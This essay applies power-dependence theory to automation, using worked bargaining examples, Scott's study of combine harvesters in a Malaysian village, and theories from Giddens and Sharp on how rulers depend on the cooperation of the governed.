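Two things determine how much one party, A, depends on another, B. A's dependence rises with how much A wants the things B helps A to get, and it falls with how easily A could get them elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere also counts, so a vacancy across the street makes a worker more independent than one at the other end of the country. Emerson writes A's dependence on B as Dab and A's power over B as Pab. He defines this power as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. The theory then comes down to two equations:

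Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. A tenant with nowhere else to live will put up with a lot from the landlord, and a landlord who can find no other tenant will put up with late rent. If both are true, their powers are equal but do not cancel out, because each can still get a lot out of the other. Emerson calls the difference between the two powers a power advantage and the average of the two dependences the cohesion of the relation.

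Giddens said that even the most autonomous agent is in some degree dependent. Emerson writes the degree to which actor A depends on actor B as Dab, and his theory allows it to fall to zero.

Emerson uses an example about children to show how a new alternative shifts power. A and B are each other's only playmates, so they take turns choosing the game. Then C moves into the neighborhood and makes friends with A but not with B. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, possibly without any of the children understanding why. B is as good a playmate as before and C has done nothing to B, but A now needs B less because C is a substitute.

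The example also suggests why useful people can have little power. Emerson asks whether a baseball team values its pitcher above its center fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find. He thinks scarcity is decisive in how such valuations develop. The waiter whose employer has ten applications in a drawer does useful work but has little power because many others could do it.

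### Four ways to rebalance a relation

Emerson thought unequal relations were unstable, because the stronger party uses its advantage and the weaker party looks for relief. Sometimes the weaker party only makes the demands less painful, for instance by coming to believe that obedience is right. Emerson calls this cost reduction, and it need not change the balance of power. To change the balance, somebody has to alter one of the four quantities behind the two dependences, so there are exactly four balancing operations:

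1. The weaker party comes to want less of what the stronger party provides.
2. The weaker party finds other sources of it.
3. The stronger party comes to want more of what the weaker party provides, typically because the weaker party offers prestige or other rewards.
4. The stronger party loses its alternatives, typically because the people who could have served as alternatives form a coalition.

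If an employer has found a machine that does a worker's job, the worker can still try to want less. This weakens the employer's power over her but gives her no power over him, as with the prisoners at Wellingborough who were content with tobacco and a cell. She also still has to eat, even if she gives up her car. She can grow her own food if she has land, or look for another employer, which works as long as one still wants what she can do.

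Prestige is harder for a machine to offer. Like Hegel's master, the employer may want recognition that no machine can give him, but this helps the worker only if he wants recognition from her in particular.

A machine weakens the fourth operation, coalition, more than the others. When C arrives, B can make friends with C, and the two can agree to play with A only on terms that suit them both, but a worker can't make such an agreement with a machine. Workers can only keep the employer from using it, by getting it banned or by breaking it. Marx writes in *Capital Volume One* that riots by ribbon weavers in seventeenth-century Leiden led the town council to prohibit a loom that wove many ribbons at once, and that the senate of Hamburg had one burned in public. To get the ban, the Leiden weavers needed a council that would listen to them or at least feared riots.

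In *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, Blau (1964) argues that someone who needs a benefit from another person can avoid submitting by giving something in return, going elsewhere, using force or learning to do without. Emerson's four operations leave out force, though his broad notion of dependence can include it. For example, the landowner who has bought a harvester still depends on the farmers not to burn down his barn, so he needs a fence, a guard or their goodwill.

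### One employer and one worker

Emerson's equations have no units, but a simple bargain can supply them. Suppose an employer and a worker can together produce 100 a week. If they fail to agree, the worker can earn 20 elsewhere, which is her fallback. The employer's fallback is what he would make without her. Suppose also that they split equally whatever they produce beyond the sum of their fallbacks. The equal split is a simplification, but *Network Bargaining* (2009), a paper on how bargainers in a network divide wealth, notes that most theories of bargaining make the division depend on what each side gains over its fallback.

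If the employer can produce nothing without the worker, his fallback is 0. The worker's fallback is 20, so a deal that yields 100 creates a gain of 80. Each side gets its fallback plus half the gain, which gives the worker 60 and the employer 40.

Now a salesman offers the employer a machine that would do the whole job for 60 a week. The employer would make 40 with the machine, so his fallback rises to 40 and the gain from a deal with the worker falls to 40. She gets her fallback of 20 plus half the gain, or 40. She loses a third of her pay even though the employer hasn't bought the machine and she works the same hours and produces the same goods.

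| Weekly cost of the machine | Employer's fallback | Gain from a deal | Worker gets | Employer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 90 | No deal | 20, elsewhere | 90 |

As long as there is a deal, the worker gets 60 minus half the employer's fallback. When his fallback reaches 80, the job pays her no more than she could earn elsewhere. Above 80, no wage would satisfy them both, so he buys the machine. Anyone who looked only at layoffs would miss the fall in her pay from 60 to 20 and record only the layoff, which in this example costs her nothing.

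If we measure each side's dependence by what it would lose without the deal, both sides lose 40 in the first row of the table, 20 in the second and nothing in the third. This is the pattern in the power-dependence solution, a mathematical development of Emerson's theory, which Bonacich (2011) illustrates in *The Power-Dependence Solution to Five Exchange Networks*. The solution assumes that both partners in every exchange have equally good alternatives outside it. The relation is balanced in Emerson's sense in all three rows, even though the worker's pay falls by two thirds, so balance does not mean an equal or fair division. The machine reduces the cohesion of the relation until neither side has any power over the other.

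The worker's fallback may not stay at 20 either. If other employers can buy the same machine, she may be unable to earn anything elsewhere. If the machine costs 60, she would then get 30 instead of 40. If it costs 20, she would get 10, and the employer would keep her until the machine cost him nothing. A worker with nowhere else to go may therefore keep her job longer than one with good alternatives, but on worse terms. Marx described a similar pressure in the nineteenth century, when workers who had lost their trades to machinery crowded into the occupations that were easiest to enter and drove down pay there.

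### Wages under the threat of automation

Economists have looked for this effect in actual wages. Leduc and Liu (2021), in *Robots or Workers?*, built a model of the American economy in which a firm that fails to fill a vacancy can keep it open and may automate it later. This option gives the firm a better fallback in wage bargaining, which holds down wages even if the firm never buys a robot. Workers are scarce in a boom and would otherwise be in their strongest position to ask for more, but automation also becomes more profitable then, so the threat of replacement grows.

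Leduc and Liu fitted their model to quarterly data from 1985 to 2018, in which the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people fluctuates about 37 times as much as real wages do. The fitted model reproduces this figure, while a version without automation gives about 9. This is indirect evidence for the mechanism, because they inferred the threat of automation from movements in the whole economy and did not observe anyone bargaining. They suspect that the threat of moving work abroad could have similar effects. In their model, the option to automate also helps workers in one way, because it makes a vacancy more valuable and so leads firms to create more of them.

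Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, used American survey data and an index of how easily each occupation could be automated. He found that the threat of automation lowers wages, especially where unions are stronger. One possible reason is that a strong union wins workers a larger share of the gain from the bargain, so they lose more when a machine shrinks that gain. If a union wins the worker three quarters of the gain instead of half, she gets 80 without the machine and 50 when it is available for 60, a loss of 30. A worker who gets only a quarter of the gain goes from 40 to 30, a loss of 10. The union member loses more but is still better paid. Because Arnoud compared occupations, some of the difference could reflect other differences between easily automated jobs and the rest.

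### Three workers and an owner

So far the worker has bargained alone, but workers who are individually replaceable can still have bargaining power as a group. Suppose the owner of a workshop employs three people. Any two of them can produce 120 a week, the same as all three, but one alone can produce nothing. If any one of them leaves, the owner loses no output, so none of them can get a raise by threatening to quit. But if all three leave together, the owner loses the whole 120.

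If the three bargain as one and have no other income, an equal split with the owner gives them 60, or 20 each. If they bargain separately, the owner can play them off against one another, because he needs only two of them. Once one worker leaves for good, either of the other two can stop production alone, so the owner has good reason to keep a spare worker available.

Now the owner can get a machine that does the whole job for 40. Without any workers he would still make 80, so a joint walkout costs him only 40. Splitting that 40 equally with him would give the three workers 20 in total, less than 7 each. If the machine is free, a joint walkout costs him nothing, and the workers have nothing to bargain with, however united they are. One worker's threat to quit is worth nothing with or without the machine, so someone who looked only at individual workers would miss the change.

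### Strikebreakers and the reserve army

Strikebreakers can have the same immediate effect as the machine. If three people are waiting at the gate and the owner can hire two of them to do the job for a total of 40, a strike by the original three costs him 40. But the newcomers can also refuse to work. If all six refuse and the owner can't hire anyone else, he loses 120 again. Emerson read Marx's appeal to the workers of the world as a call for this kind of coalition.

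Marx thought that capitalists needed the unemployed as well as the employed. He argued that workers who lose their jobs to machines join a surplus of workers at the capitalists' disposal, which he called the industrial reserve army. In slack times its members compete for jobs and keep wages low, and when trade picks up they supply labor that would otherwise be scarce and expensive. Their competition also makes employed workers accept longer hours, which leaves fewer jobs for the unemployed. The third worker in the workshop plays the same role. Even outside the gate, his presence stops either of the two inside from threatening to leave.

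Marx quotes Herman Merivale, a former Oxford professor of political economy, who imagined Britain sending several hundred thousand surplus workers abroad during a slump. Merivale expected a labor shortage as soon as demand returned, because replacing adult workers takes a generation. Manufacturers therefore needed these people even while they had no work for them. This need also explains why Marx thought trade unions endangered capitalists when they tried to organize the employed and the unemployed together.

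Such coalitions are hard to form in practice. Someone who has not eaten properly for a week may take a striker's job, particularly if the striker lives in another town or has never shown interest in the unemployed. Workers were indispensable as a class, which gave them a great deal of potential counter-power, but this did not feed the person deciding whether to cross a picket line.

Nineteenth-century machines made particular workers dispensable, but not the working class as a whole. Marx writes that when a machine takes over a worker's skill, the worker becomes "unsaleable, like paper money thrown out of currency". But people still had to build the machine and dig the coal for it. In one of Marx's examples, a carpet manufacturer employs a hundred workers at £30 a year each, then dismisses fifty and spends the £1,500 saved in wages on machinery. Part of that money pays the mechanics who build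 the machinery, but Marx points out that there are fewer of them than dismissed workers, and that their work ends once the machinery is built. He also saw that machines were already taking over the making of machines.

If the 40 that the workshop's machine costs goes to mechanics whom nobody can replace, a joint walkout by the mechanics and the three workers costs the owner 120. Workers as a whole then keep their counter-power, although the three have lost theirs. If other machines build, power and repair the workshop's machine, there may be nobody else whose refusal to work would raise the cost of a walkout to the owner. Only this second kind of substitute threatens the position of workers as a whole, and people disagree about whether AI will become one.

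Employers have reasons to look for such substitutes when workers are strong. Marx called machinery "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes". He cites James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who brought in self-acting tools after the engineers' strikes of 1851 and halved the number of men he employed. An employer who faces a strong union is the more dependent party, so he too can use Emerson's second operation, finding other sources. Workers who use their counter-power may therefore win a raise but also lead their employer to mechanize sooner.

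### Assumptions behind the free machine

The free machine reduces the workers' counter-power to zero only if it is a perfect substitute. If it produced goods worth 110 instead of 120, a joint walkout would still cost the owner 10. If it could produce the full 120 but needed a person to restart it every morning, a walkout by everyone able to restart it would cost the owner 120. The workers' remaining power therefore depends on how much the owner could still produce if they all left, and the share of the work that the machine does is a poor guide to that.

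The example also assumes that the workers cannot sabotage the machine. Three people with hammers could put a free machine that makes 120 a week out of use until the owner repaired it. Their power would then come from the harm they could do, which is Blau's third alternative to submission. The owner could hire guards to protect the machine, but he would then depend on them.

The example also leaves out voting. If their votes gave them a say in how the town taxes the machine, the workers would still have some power over the owner, as long as he could not ignore or control the town council.

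Finally, the owner in the example has no sympathy for the workers, but real people are often less ruthless. In laboratory experiments on bargaining networks, Cook et al. found that a person's position in the network affected how much power they exercised, even when they did not know their position. But commitments to particular partners and concern for fairness restrained people from using their power. A worker may therefore get more than the arithmetic predicts.

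However, some of that sympathy may come from the two sides relying on each other. Gulati and Sytch (2007), writing about relations between firms, argue that partners who depend heavily on each other develop warmer feelings and more trust, partly because both have a stake in getting along. Between employer and worker, that mutual dependence shrinks as the machine gets cheaper. An owner who has shared a workshop with three people for twenty years may keep paying them after he stops needing them, but an investor who buys the workshop from him may never have met them.

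## People whose labor is not wanted

An owner who no longer needs his workers may forget about them. They are worse off if they are also in his way, for instance because they live on land he wants. The American Marxist sociologist Erik Olin Wright thought that people in this position suffer a different and often more dangerous kind of oppression than exploited workers do.

### Exploitation and exclusion

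In *Class Counts* (1997), Wright sets three conditions for exploitation. The exploiters are better off because the exploited are worse off. This happens because something, usually property law, keeps the exploited from using productive resources such as land or machines. This exclusion benefits the exploiters because it lets them appropriate the fruits of other people's labor. A landlord who owns every field in a valley meets all three conditions if his neighbors must work for him in order to eat and he keeps much of what they grow.

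Suppose the landlord turns the fields into a deer park. He still gains by keeping his neighbors off the land, and they still go hungry, but he no longer takes any of their labor. Wright calls this nonexploitative economic oppression, which can be shortened to exclusion. If the neighbors vanished overnight, a landlord who exploited them would lose his income, but one who only excluded them would lose nothing and would no longer need a gamekeeper to keep them out.

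Wright contrasts European settlers in North America with white employers in South Africa. The settlers mostly wanted land, and an empty continent would have suited them better. The employers also took land, but they needed Africans to work in their mines and on their farms, and would have ruined themselves by getting rid of them. Wright thought this difference helps to explain why settlers in North America turned to genocide when the people they displaced resisted, and why whites in South Africa did not.

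The contrast is a little too simple. While French and British fur traders relied on Native Americans to trap and to fight, Native nations could play one empire off against the other. Those nations lost most of their leverage when farmers replaced the traders. Exploiters do not always keep people alive, either. Many Caribbean sugar planters worked enslaved people to death because the slave trade made it cheap to buy others.

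Wright's view of exploited people's power is close to Giddens's. He argues that people always keep some control over how hard they work, and that force alone seldom gets careful work out of them, so exploiters have to moderate their demands and win some consent. Excluded people can fight back, but excluders have no economic reason to seek their cooperation, so Wright expected conflicts with them to turn bloody quickly.

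The landlord with the deer park does want his neighbors to stay out, and if staying out counts as compliance, they can withhold it by poaching. But he could also keep them out by building a wall or driving them from the valley, and the more they poach, the more he gains from doing either. A strike gives an employer a reason to come to terms with the strikers. Poaching may give the landlord a reason to pay his neighbors off, but it also gives him a reason to get rid of them.

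Giddens's argument applies only when a superior needs compliance, so none of this refutes it. It no longer applies once the landlord has his wall and wants nothing else from his neighbors.

### Combine harvesters in Sedaka

People can go from being exploited to being excluded within a few years, without losing any legal right. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), Scott describes how this happened in a Malaysian village of seventy households, where he did fieldwork between 1978 and 1980. He called the village Sedaka to protect its residents.

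Sedaka lies in the Muda region, Malaysia's main rice-growing area. In the early 1970s a large irrigation scheme allowed farmers there to grow two crops a year instead of one, which doubled the work of planting, cutting and threshing. Labor was already getting scarcer, because the government had restricted migrant workers from Thailand, and a tobacco boom kept workers from the Malaysian state of Kelantan at home. Between 1971 and 1976 the cost of having a relong of rice (0.71 acres) cut and threshed rose from about M$28 to M$60, while consumer prices rose by 44 percent. Poor villagers rebuilt their houses, bought bicycles and held bigger weddings.

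Farmers who needed workers at the busiest times tried to stay on good terms with them. Many paid part of the harvest wages months in advance, when poor families were running out of rice, though workers who took the advance received up to 30 percent less. Farmers fed the women who transplanted the seedlings a proper midday meal, such as fish curry. After the harvest, many gave their workers extra rice as a form of Islamic tithe. Scott thought the advances and gifts also helped farmers secure labor for the next season.

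Higher wages and a second harvest also made it profitable to buy combine harvesters, which cut and thresh in one operation. Syndicates of businessmen bought them for nearly M$200,000 each and hired them out. In 1975 workers harvested almost all the rice in Muda by hand. By 1980 combines harvested about 80 percent of the crop. In Sedaka, combines harvested 15 percent of the land in the irrigated season of 1977, 60 percent in the same season of 1979, and more than 80 percent a year later.

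Cutting and threshing had made up about 55 percent of the wages farmers paid for rice work. Because combines now harvested 80 percent of the crop, Scott calculates that laborers across Muda lost 44 percent of their wages from rice work. Small tenants lost about 15 percent of their net income, and small farmers who owned their land lost 11 percent. Landless laborers lost far more. In Sedaka, Scott asked people what they used to earn from a season's harvest work and what they earned now. He considered their answers rough but fairly reliable, because the villagers remembered wages strikingly well.

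| Household members | Before the combines spread | In 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Karim, a tenant with 2 relong | M$300–400 | about M$100 |
| Rosni, a widow with 4 rented relong, and her eldest daughter | M$350 | M$70 |
| Mat "halus" and his wife, landless | nearly M$600 | M$200 |
| Pak Yah, his wife and four of their children, landless | up to M$1,400 | about M$800 |

The poor also lost the grain they used to glean. When workers threshed by hand, some rice stayed on the stalks, and women and children from at least fourteen families went into the fields afterward to collect it. Mat "halus" and his family had gathered as much as fifteen sacks in a good month, enough to feed them for much of the year. He and his wife now followed the combines and winnowed the grain that spilled when the machines jammed or turned sharply.

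### Why refusing to work lost its force

Poor people in Muda tried to stop the combine harvesters. Saboteurs threw batteries into irrigation ditches, put sand in fuel tanks and burned at least one combine. In Sedaka, some of the women's transplanting gangs tried something closer to a strike. Combines could not plant rice, so the women still had work to withhold from farmers who hired combines. They let it be known that they were reluctant to plant for these farmers, and put off doing so. They did not announce a boycott, which would have made it harder to back down. The farmers could bring in gangs from outside, and the women gave in rather than lose the planting work as well.

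Afterward, poor villagers told Scott that it made no difference whether one protested. He warns against mistaking this for approval, since people also put up with the weather without thinking it just. The poor villagers never brought up land reform in conversation, but almost all the smallholders were enthusiastic when he asked about it.

Farmers soon needed less labor for planting, too, because they could scatter seed over the field instead of paying women to transplant seedlings in rows. Rice sown this way grows unevenly and is harder to cut by hand, so it would normally have cost more to harvest. But hiring a combine cost the same per relong however the rice was sown. Villagers scattered seed on about 15 percent of their land in the main season of 1979–80 and on nearly 40 percent two years later. The combine thus weakened the women's control over planting, even though the machine did no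 planting.

People still had to cut some rice by hand, mostly in deep fields or where wind and rain had flattened the crop, but there were now far more workers than jobs. Farmers had previously negotiated a price with the leader of a gang, who spoke for all its members. Scott saw the beginnings of a trade union in some of these gangs. Now farmers could hire women one by one for the morning, choose whom they wanted and pay less. By the main harvest of 1980, they hired this way for nearly half of the rice that women still cut by hand. Farmers reduced the midday meal to bread and tea and then stopped providing it. They also stopped paying wages in advance, and few still gave the extra rice.

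The poor were divided over the machines. A strong man could earn M$16 to M$18 a day threshing at the height of the harvest, so a small tenant who spent those days on his own plot gave up good wages elsewhere. It made sense for him to hire a combine, but each tenant who did so helped the combines replace the work he was hoping to get. Scott counts forty-six families, more than half the village, for whom the combines were a benefit or at worst a mixed blessing. The transplanting gangs could hardly expect these families to join a boycott.

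Scott describes how poor people resist without openly rebelling, in ways that include foot-dragging, desertion, false compliance, feigned ignorance, pilfering, slander, arson and sabotage. The combines made some of these impossible for the threshers they replaced. An unemployed thresher cannot work slowly or pretend not to understand orders. He can still steal rice, spread rumors about a rich farmer or damage a machine. But the farmer can post a guard against theft and sabotage, and because he no longer needs the thresher's labor, he does not risk losing his harvest by refusing to make peace.

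Even leaving no longer gave the poor any leverage. Malay peasants had traditionally answered oppression by moving away, which hurt rulers who were short of people and could do little to keep them. When the court of Kedah, Sedaka's state, tried to conscript labor for a road in 1864, many of its subjects left for the south. In the late 1970s poor men from Sedaka left to work on building sites in Kuala Lumpur and Penang. This helped their families survive but put no pressure on farmers who had already stopped needing them. Scott writes that if such people were no longer exploited, theirs was "the freedom of the unemployed, the redundant."

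### Pushed off the land and not hired

In *To Make Live or Let Die?* (2010), the anthropologist Tania Li writes about rural people in Asia who lose their land and have much less chance of finding work. She argues that companies and governments often want their land but have no use for the people. She thinks it is implausible to count them in Marx's industrial reserve army, because nobody is likely to hire them.

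*Surplus Populations*, Li's later overview of this work, criticizes a 2008 World Bank report for assuming that people in every country would eventually move from farms to factories. The factories may open somewhere else, and new manufacturing jobs in China do not help highlanders who lose their land on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi.

If nobody profits from keeping people alive whose labor is not wanted, who will do it, and why? Li takes her title from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who thought modern governments had taken on the task of making people live but could also let them die. She compares India with Indonesia. In 2001 Indian right-to-food campaigners went to the Supreme Court, which ordered state governments to provide cooked lunches in primary schools. In 2005 parliament promised every rural household up to a hundred days of paid work a year. In Indonesia, the army and its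 allies killed around half a million people in 1965 and 1966 and destroyed the Communist Party and the peasant organizations linked to it, so villagers who lost their land decades later had few organized allies.

According to Li, whether such people get protection depends on politics. They need parties, campaigners, judges or officials who take up their cause and are strong enough to get results. Employers' need for labor does not explain the difference between the two countries, since employers in both had little use for the dispossessed.

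The comparison between India and Indonesia is inconclusive because the countries differ in so many other ways. Indonesia also did not abandon its poor altogether. After the financial crisis of 1998, for example, the government sold them cheap rice. The Indian case, meanwhile, does not show that a government will protect people it does not need. The government that introduced the work guarantee depended on left-wing parties for its majority in parliament, and those parties depended on voters, including villagers who could withhold their votes even if no employer wanted their labor.

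### Is labor the main source of counter-power?

Events in Sedaka seem to support Marx. Although rich and poor villagers shared a religion and many were related, most of the advances, meals and gifts disappeared within about three years of the first combines. This suggests that the farmers' generosity had depended largely on their need for workers.

Some Marxists complain that Giddens makes this hard to see. He put relations of autonomy and dependence in general where Marx had put labor, so that a thresher, a prisoner and a newborn baby all count as subordinates with some resources. For a Marxist, workers have a special kind of power because the people above them live on what the workers produce. The dispute matters a great deal to Marxists because, as Wright observes in *Foundations of Class Analysis in the Marxist Tradition*, they use the concept of class to explain more than any other tradition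 does, including the course of history.

Giddens did intend to give labor a smaller role. In *A Contemporary Critique of Historical Materialism* (1981), he argues for treating Marx's general claims about human history with great caution and discarding some of them. He keeps the more abstract ideas about human practice scattered through Marx's writings, and he is much less critical of what Marx wrote about capitalism. Wright notes in *Giddens's Critique of Marxism* (1983) that Giddens's view of the capitalist labor process was closer to orthodox Marxism than that of many Marxists at the time.

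Wright also thought Giddens was largely right to criticize Marxists for explaining institutions by the functions they perform for capitalism. Li's comparison gives this criticism some support. If governments kept poor people alive only because capitalists needed a reserve of labor, they would have had no reason to feed people nobody would hire. Wright was less convinced by Giddens's charge that Marxists reduce the differences between societies to class, because he thought it relied on a concept of class that many Marxists did not share.

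The critics have a point about Giddens's phrase "all forms of dependence." It covers both a landlord's farmhands and the neighbors outside his deer park, but only the farmhands can withhold work from him.

But useful work gives people little power when they are easy to replace. The poor of Sedaka had harvested other people's rice even before the irrigation scheme, but they gained the upper hand only for a few years in the 1970s, when workers were scarce. People can also withhold things other than labor. The hunger strikers in Holloway did no work for the government, yet it released them.

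Labor has some advantages over other sources of counter-power. Almost every healthy adult can work, however poor, and can stop working without a weapon or anyone's permission. An employer needs the work again the next day, so workers who lose one dispute may get another chance. People who work side by side can find out fairly easily who else is dissatisfied. For the poor, labor has probably been the most dependable source of counter-power, so losing it is serious even if they keep others.

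Kinship also restrained landlords in Muda. Most tenants there were related to their landlords and paid less than the market rent, and a landlord could not easily charge a relative more. But villagers accepted that he could take the land back to farm it himself or give it to his children. When combines and rising rice prices made farming more profitable for landlords, kinship kept rents down for tenants who stayed but did little to protect tenants from losing the land.

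The rice growers also had some influence over the government. According to Scott, the Malaysian state got very little of its revenue from them, but relied on them for food and political stability. In January 1980 thousands of them gathered in the state capital, Alor Setar, to demand a higher price for their rice, and late that year the government raised it by about 30 percent. Scott was certain that the demonstration was part of the reason. Large farmers gained most because they had the most rice to sell, while landless laborers such as Pak Yah had none to sell.

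## Why governments respond to the governed

The Malaysian government raised the price of rice after the demonstration in Alor Setar partly because it needed the growers' food and wanted them calm. Giddens thought modern governments in general depend on the people they govern in a similar way. A government that tries to manage how people live needs their cooperation every day, and the more it manages, the more cooperation it needs. He used this argument in *The Nation-State and Violence* to help explain why modern states, unlike earlier ones, tend toward democracy.

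### What states began to want from their subjects

*Administrative Power, Internal Pacification* (Giddens, 1985) and the chapter that follows it contrast modern states with the kingdoms and empires before them, which Giddens calls traditional states. Most subjects of a traditional state lived in villages that its officials seldom reached. Villagers had to meet certain obligations, such as paying taxes, and the state provided a few services in return. Otherwise it mostly left them to run their own affairs. Giddens calls this segmental autonomy and describes it as an effort-bargain, like the ones prison officers strike with inmates. The state relied on the threat of military force because it had few other ways of making villagers do anything. It could not protect people who lived far from its troops against bandits, and rich merchants took armed guards even on quite short journeys. Rulers wanted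 so little from villagers that they had little reason to ask for their views on going to war.

European states later began to want much more. They collected regular statistics on their populations, applied written laws more uniformly, and set up police forces and prisons. Giddens calls this surveillance, meaning both keeping information about people and supervising them directly. Surveillance allowed states to govern at home with much less violence. In 1752 Horace Walpole complained that one had to travel in London, even at noon, as if going to battle, but during the nineteenth century the British highwayman became a figure of romance.

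Surveillance also made governments rely on more people. A king who takes a tenth of the harvest can send armed men to each village once a year. A government that taxes wages needs employers to report what they pay, workers to give their real names, clerks to check the forms and judges to settle disputes. Giddens concludes that governing through surveillance necessarily makes relations between rulers and ruled more reciprocal, which gives the ruled more openings to influence their rulers. He calls this the "structural backdrop" to the growth of polyarchy.

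Giddens takes the word polyarchy, which means rule by the many, from the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. Under polyarchy, a government keeps responding to the preferences of its citizens, whom it treats as political equals. Elections are the main way to keep it responsive, but Giddens also stresses what he calls courts of appeal, which include parliaments, law courts, newspapers and broadcasters, because debate there can influence policy. Lindblom used the term only for liberal democracies, but Giddens thinks nation-states of all kinds tend strongly toward polyarchy, and in the book's introduction he calls them "inherently polyarchic."

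The wider definition makes the claim easier to defend but harder to test. A one-party government that reads letters of complaint and keeps bread cheap responds to its citizens' preferences, even though they can't vote it out. If that counts as a step toward polyarchy, Giddens is claiming only that modern governments pay more attention to ordinary people than the pharaohs did. If it doesn't count, because the citizens are not political equals, many nation-states have gone decades without becoming polyarchies.

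### Rights as places to fight

Giddens thought people had used the openings that reciprocity gives them mainly to fight for rights. He started from the work of the British sociologist T. H. Marshall, who distinguished three kinds of citizenship rights and dated each to a different period in Britain. Civil rights, such as equal justice before the law, came mostly in the eighteenth century. Political rights, above all the vote, spread in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Economic rights, such as a minimum standard of living, came almost entirely in the twentieth.

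Giddens objected that Marshall made the growth of rights sound natural, although British authorities had conceded little without conflict. The order in which people gained rights also differed elsewhere. In Germany, Bismarck gave workers welfare rights to keep them from getting political ones. Giddens therefore treats the three kinds of rights as three arenas of conflict, each tied to a form of surveillance. Civil rights are tied to policing by the state, and people fight over them mainly in the law courts. Political rights are tied to the state's monitoring and direction of society, and people fight over them mainly in parliament. Economic rights are tied to managers' supervision of employees, and people fight over them mainly in the workplace.

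In each arena, surveillance helps both sides. A police force that records every arrest can find a suspect more easily, but the suspect's lawyer can use the same records to show that officers held him too long. Factory owners brought workers together under one roof, which made the workers easier to watch but also made it easier for them to strike. Peasants, scattered over the countryside, had found it much harder to act together. However, early industrial workers had no court of their own inside the factory. They gave up nearly all formal control over their work when they entered it, and had to win some of that control back through unions and the threat of strikes.

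Haferkamp (1992), in *Von der »Entzauberung des Staates« zur »Wiederkehr des Leviathan«*, objects that Giddens sees democracy only as a vertical relation between a state and its subjects. He argues that Giddens leaves out the classes and movements that demanded a share in power and the ways people built democratic institutions together. The objection is a little harsh, since Giddens does discuss labor movements, but there is a gap in his argument. Two governments that depend equally on their taxpayers and clerks may respond to them very differently because only one government faces an organized opposition.

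### Totalitarian rule

Stalin's Soviet Union and Hitler's Germany intruded on daily life more than almost any earlier state, and they are hard to reconcile with a theory that links surveillance to responsiveness. Shaw's *War and the Nation-State in Social Theory* summarizes Giddens's view that totalitarianism is inherent in the surveillance state and needs a wide scope of control that traditional rulers lacked. Giddens did not regard the two regimes as relapses into an older despotism. In the last chapter of his own book, he describes totalitarian rule as an extreme focusing of surveillance on goals the rulers consider urgent, combined with terror, a moral doctrine that everyone must share and, usually, a prominent leader.

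On this account, surveillance makes both polyarchy and totalitarianism possible, and struggles over citizenship rights strongly influence which one develops. This is plausible, but it weakens the claim that nation-states are inherently polyarchic. A secret police force also depends on clerks and informers, but their cooperation may only help it frighten everyone else.

East Germany shows how much a government can depend on one group, in this case foreign soldiers. In 1953 its government demanded more work for the same pay. Building workers in East Berlin went on strike on June 16, and the government withdrew the demand the same day. By then, strikers were calling for free elections. The protests spread across the country the next day, and Soviet tanks put them down. In the fall of 1989 crowds again demanded political change, but this time the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and the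 ruling party lost its hold on power within about two months. The government needed its citizens' work and cooperation in both years, but by 1989 it could no longer rely on the Soviet army to put down protests.

### Obedience and labor

The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory on cases like this. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argues that rulers have no power of their own and depend on other people to accept their authority, work for them, lend them skills, hand over material resources and punish whoever disobeys. Sharp emphasized that the police who carry out the punishment also have to obey, because people often assume that a ruler with enough police does not need anyone's consent. If police, soldiers and officials refuse, the ruler has no one to carry out orders.

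Sharp's view of agency resembles Giddens's. People obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or a sense of duty, but none of these makes obedience automatic. Even a frightened person obeys only as long as the penalty seems worse than obeying. Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, from public speeches to setting up a rival government.

One of his examples is the Kapp Putsch. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin, the elected government fled, and a right-wing official named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Workers began a general strike that shut down much of the city. Senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not release money without a proper signature. Kapp gave up after four days, though his soldiers still held the streets.

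The strikers and the civil servants both refused to cooperate, but Kapp depended on them in different ways. He needed the strikers for what they produced, such as electricity and transport, but he needed the civil servants to rule at all. Without them, nobody would have acted on his decrees, even if the electricity had stayed on. A ruler can depend on one kind of group without depending on the other. If machines produced everything in a country, the ruler would still need people to guard them, unless other machines could do that too. Conversely, a ruler may badly need miners' work but have soldiers willing to drive them back into the pits.

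Dependence on the obedience of soldiers and police also gives counter-power to fewer people than dependence on labor does. Almost any adult can withhold work, but soldiers and police usually make up no more than a percent or two of the population. Everyone else has to influence them through persuasion, shame or family ties. Rulers therefore often prefer to use troops from another region or, as in East Germany in 1953, another country.

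An individual soldier's refusal may achieve very little. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army into Beijing against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. The authorities replaced him, the army went in under other officers, and a court-martial sent Xu to prison for five years. He showed that even a government as powerful as China's relies on people who can refuse, but his counter-power was minimal rather than effective. To stop the operation, many officers would have had to refuse at about the same time, each without knowing what the others would do.

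Brian Martin, a social scientist sympathetic to Sharp, complained in 1989 that Sharp divides the world too neatly into rulers and subjects. Institutions such as armies and bureaucracies make obedience much harder to withdraw than Sharp's theory suggests. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung considered people whose superior does not want their cooperation, like the neighbors outside the deer park. He thought they needed intermediaries, ideally a chain of them, leading to somebody whose cooperation the superior does need. The neighbors, for instance, could try to win over the gamekeeper's brother.

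Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested part of Sharp's theory in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which tried to bring down a government or end an occupation. About 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more participants, and were more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. This supports Sharp, although people may be more willing to try peaceful protest where a regime is already weak. Nearly half of the nonviolent campaigns failed or won only part of what they wanted, often against rulers whose soldiers kept obeying.

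### Governments that live on oil

If governments respond to their people because they need them, a government that needs its people less should respond to them less. Oil-rich states provide a partial test. A ruler who can sell oil abroad may not need to tax his subjects much, so he does not have to worry that they will refuse to pay.

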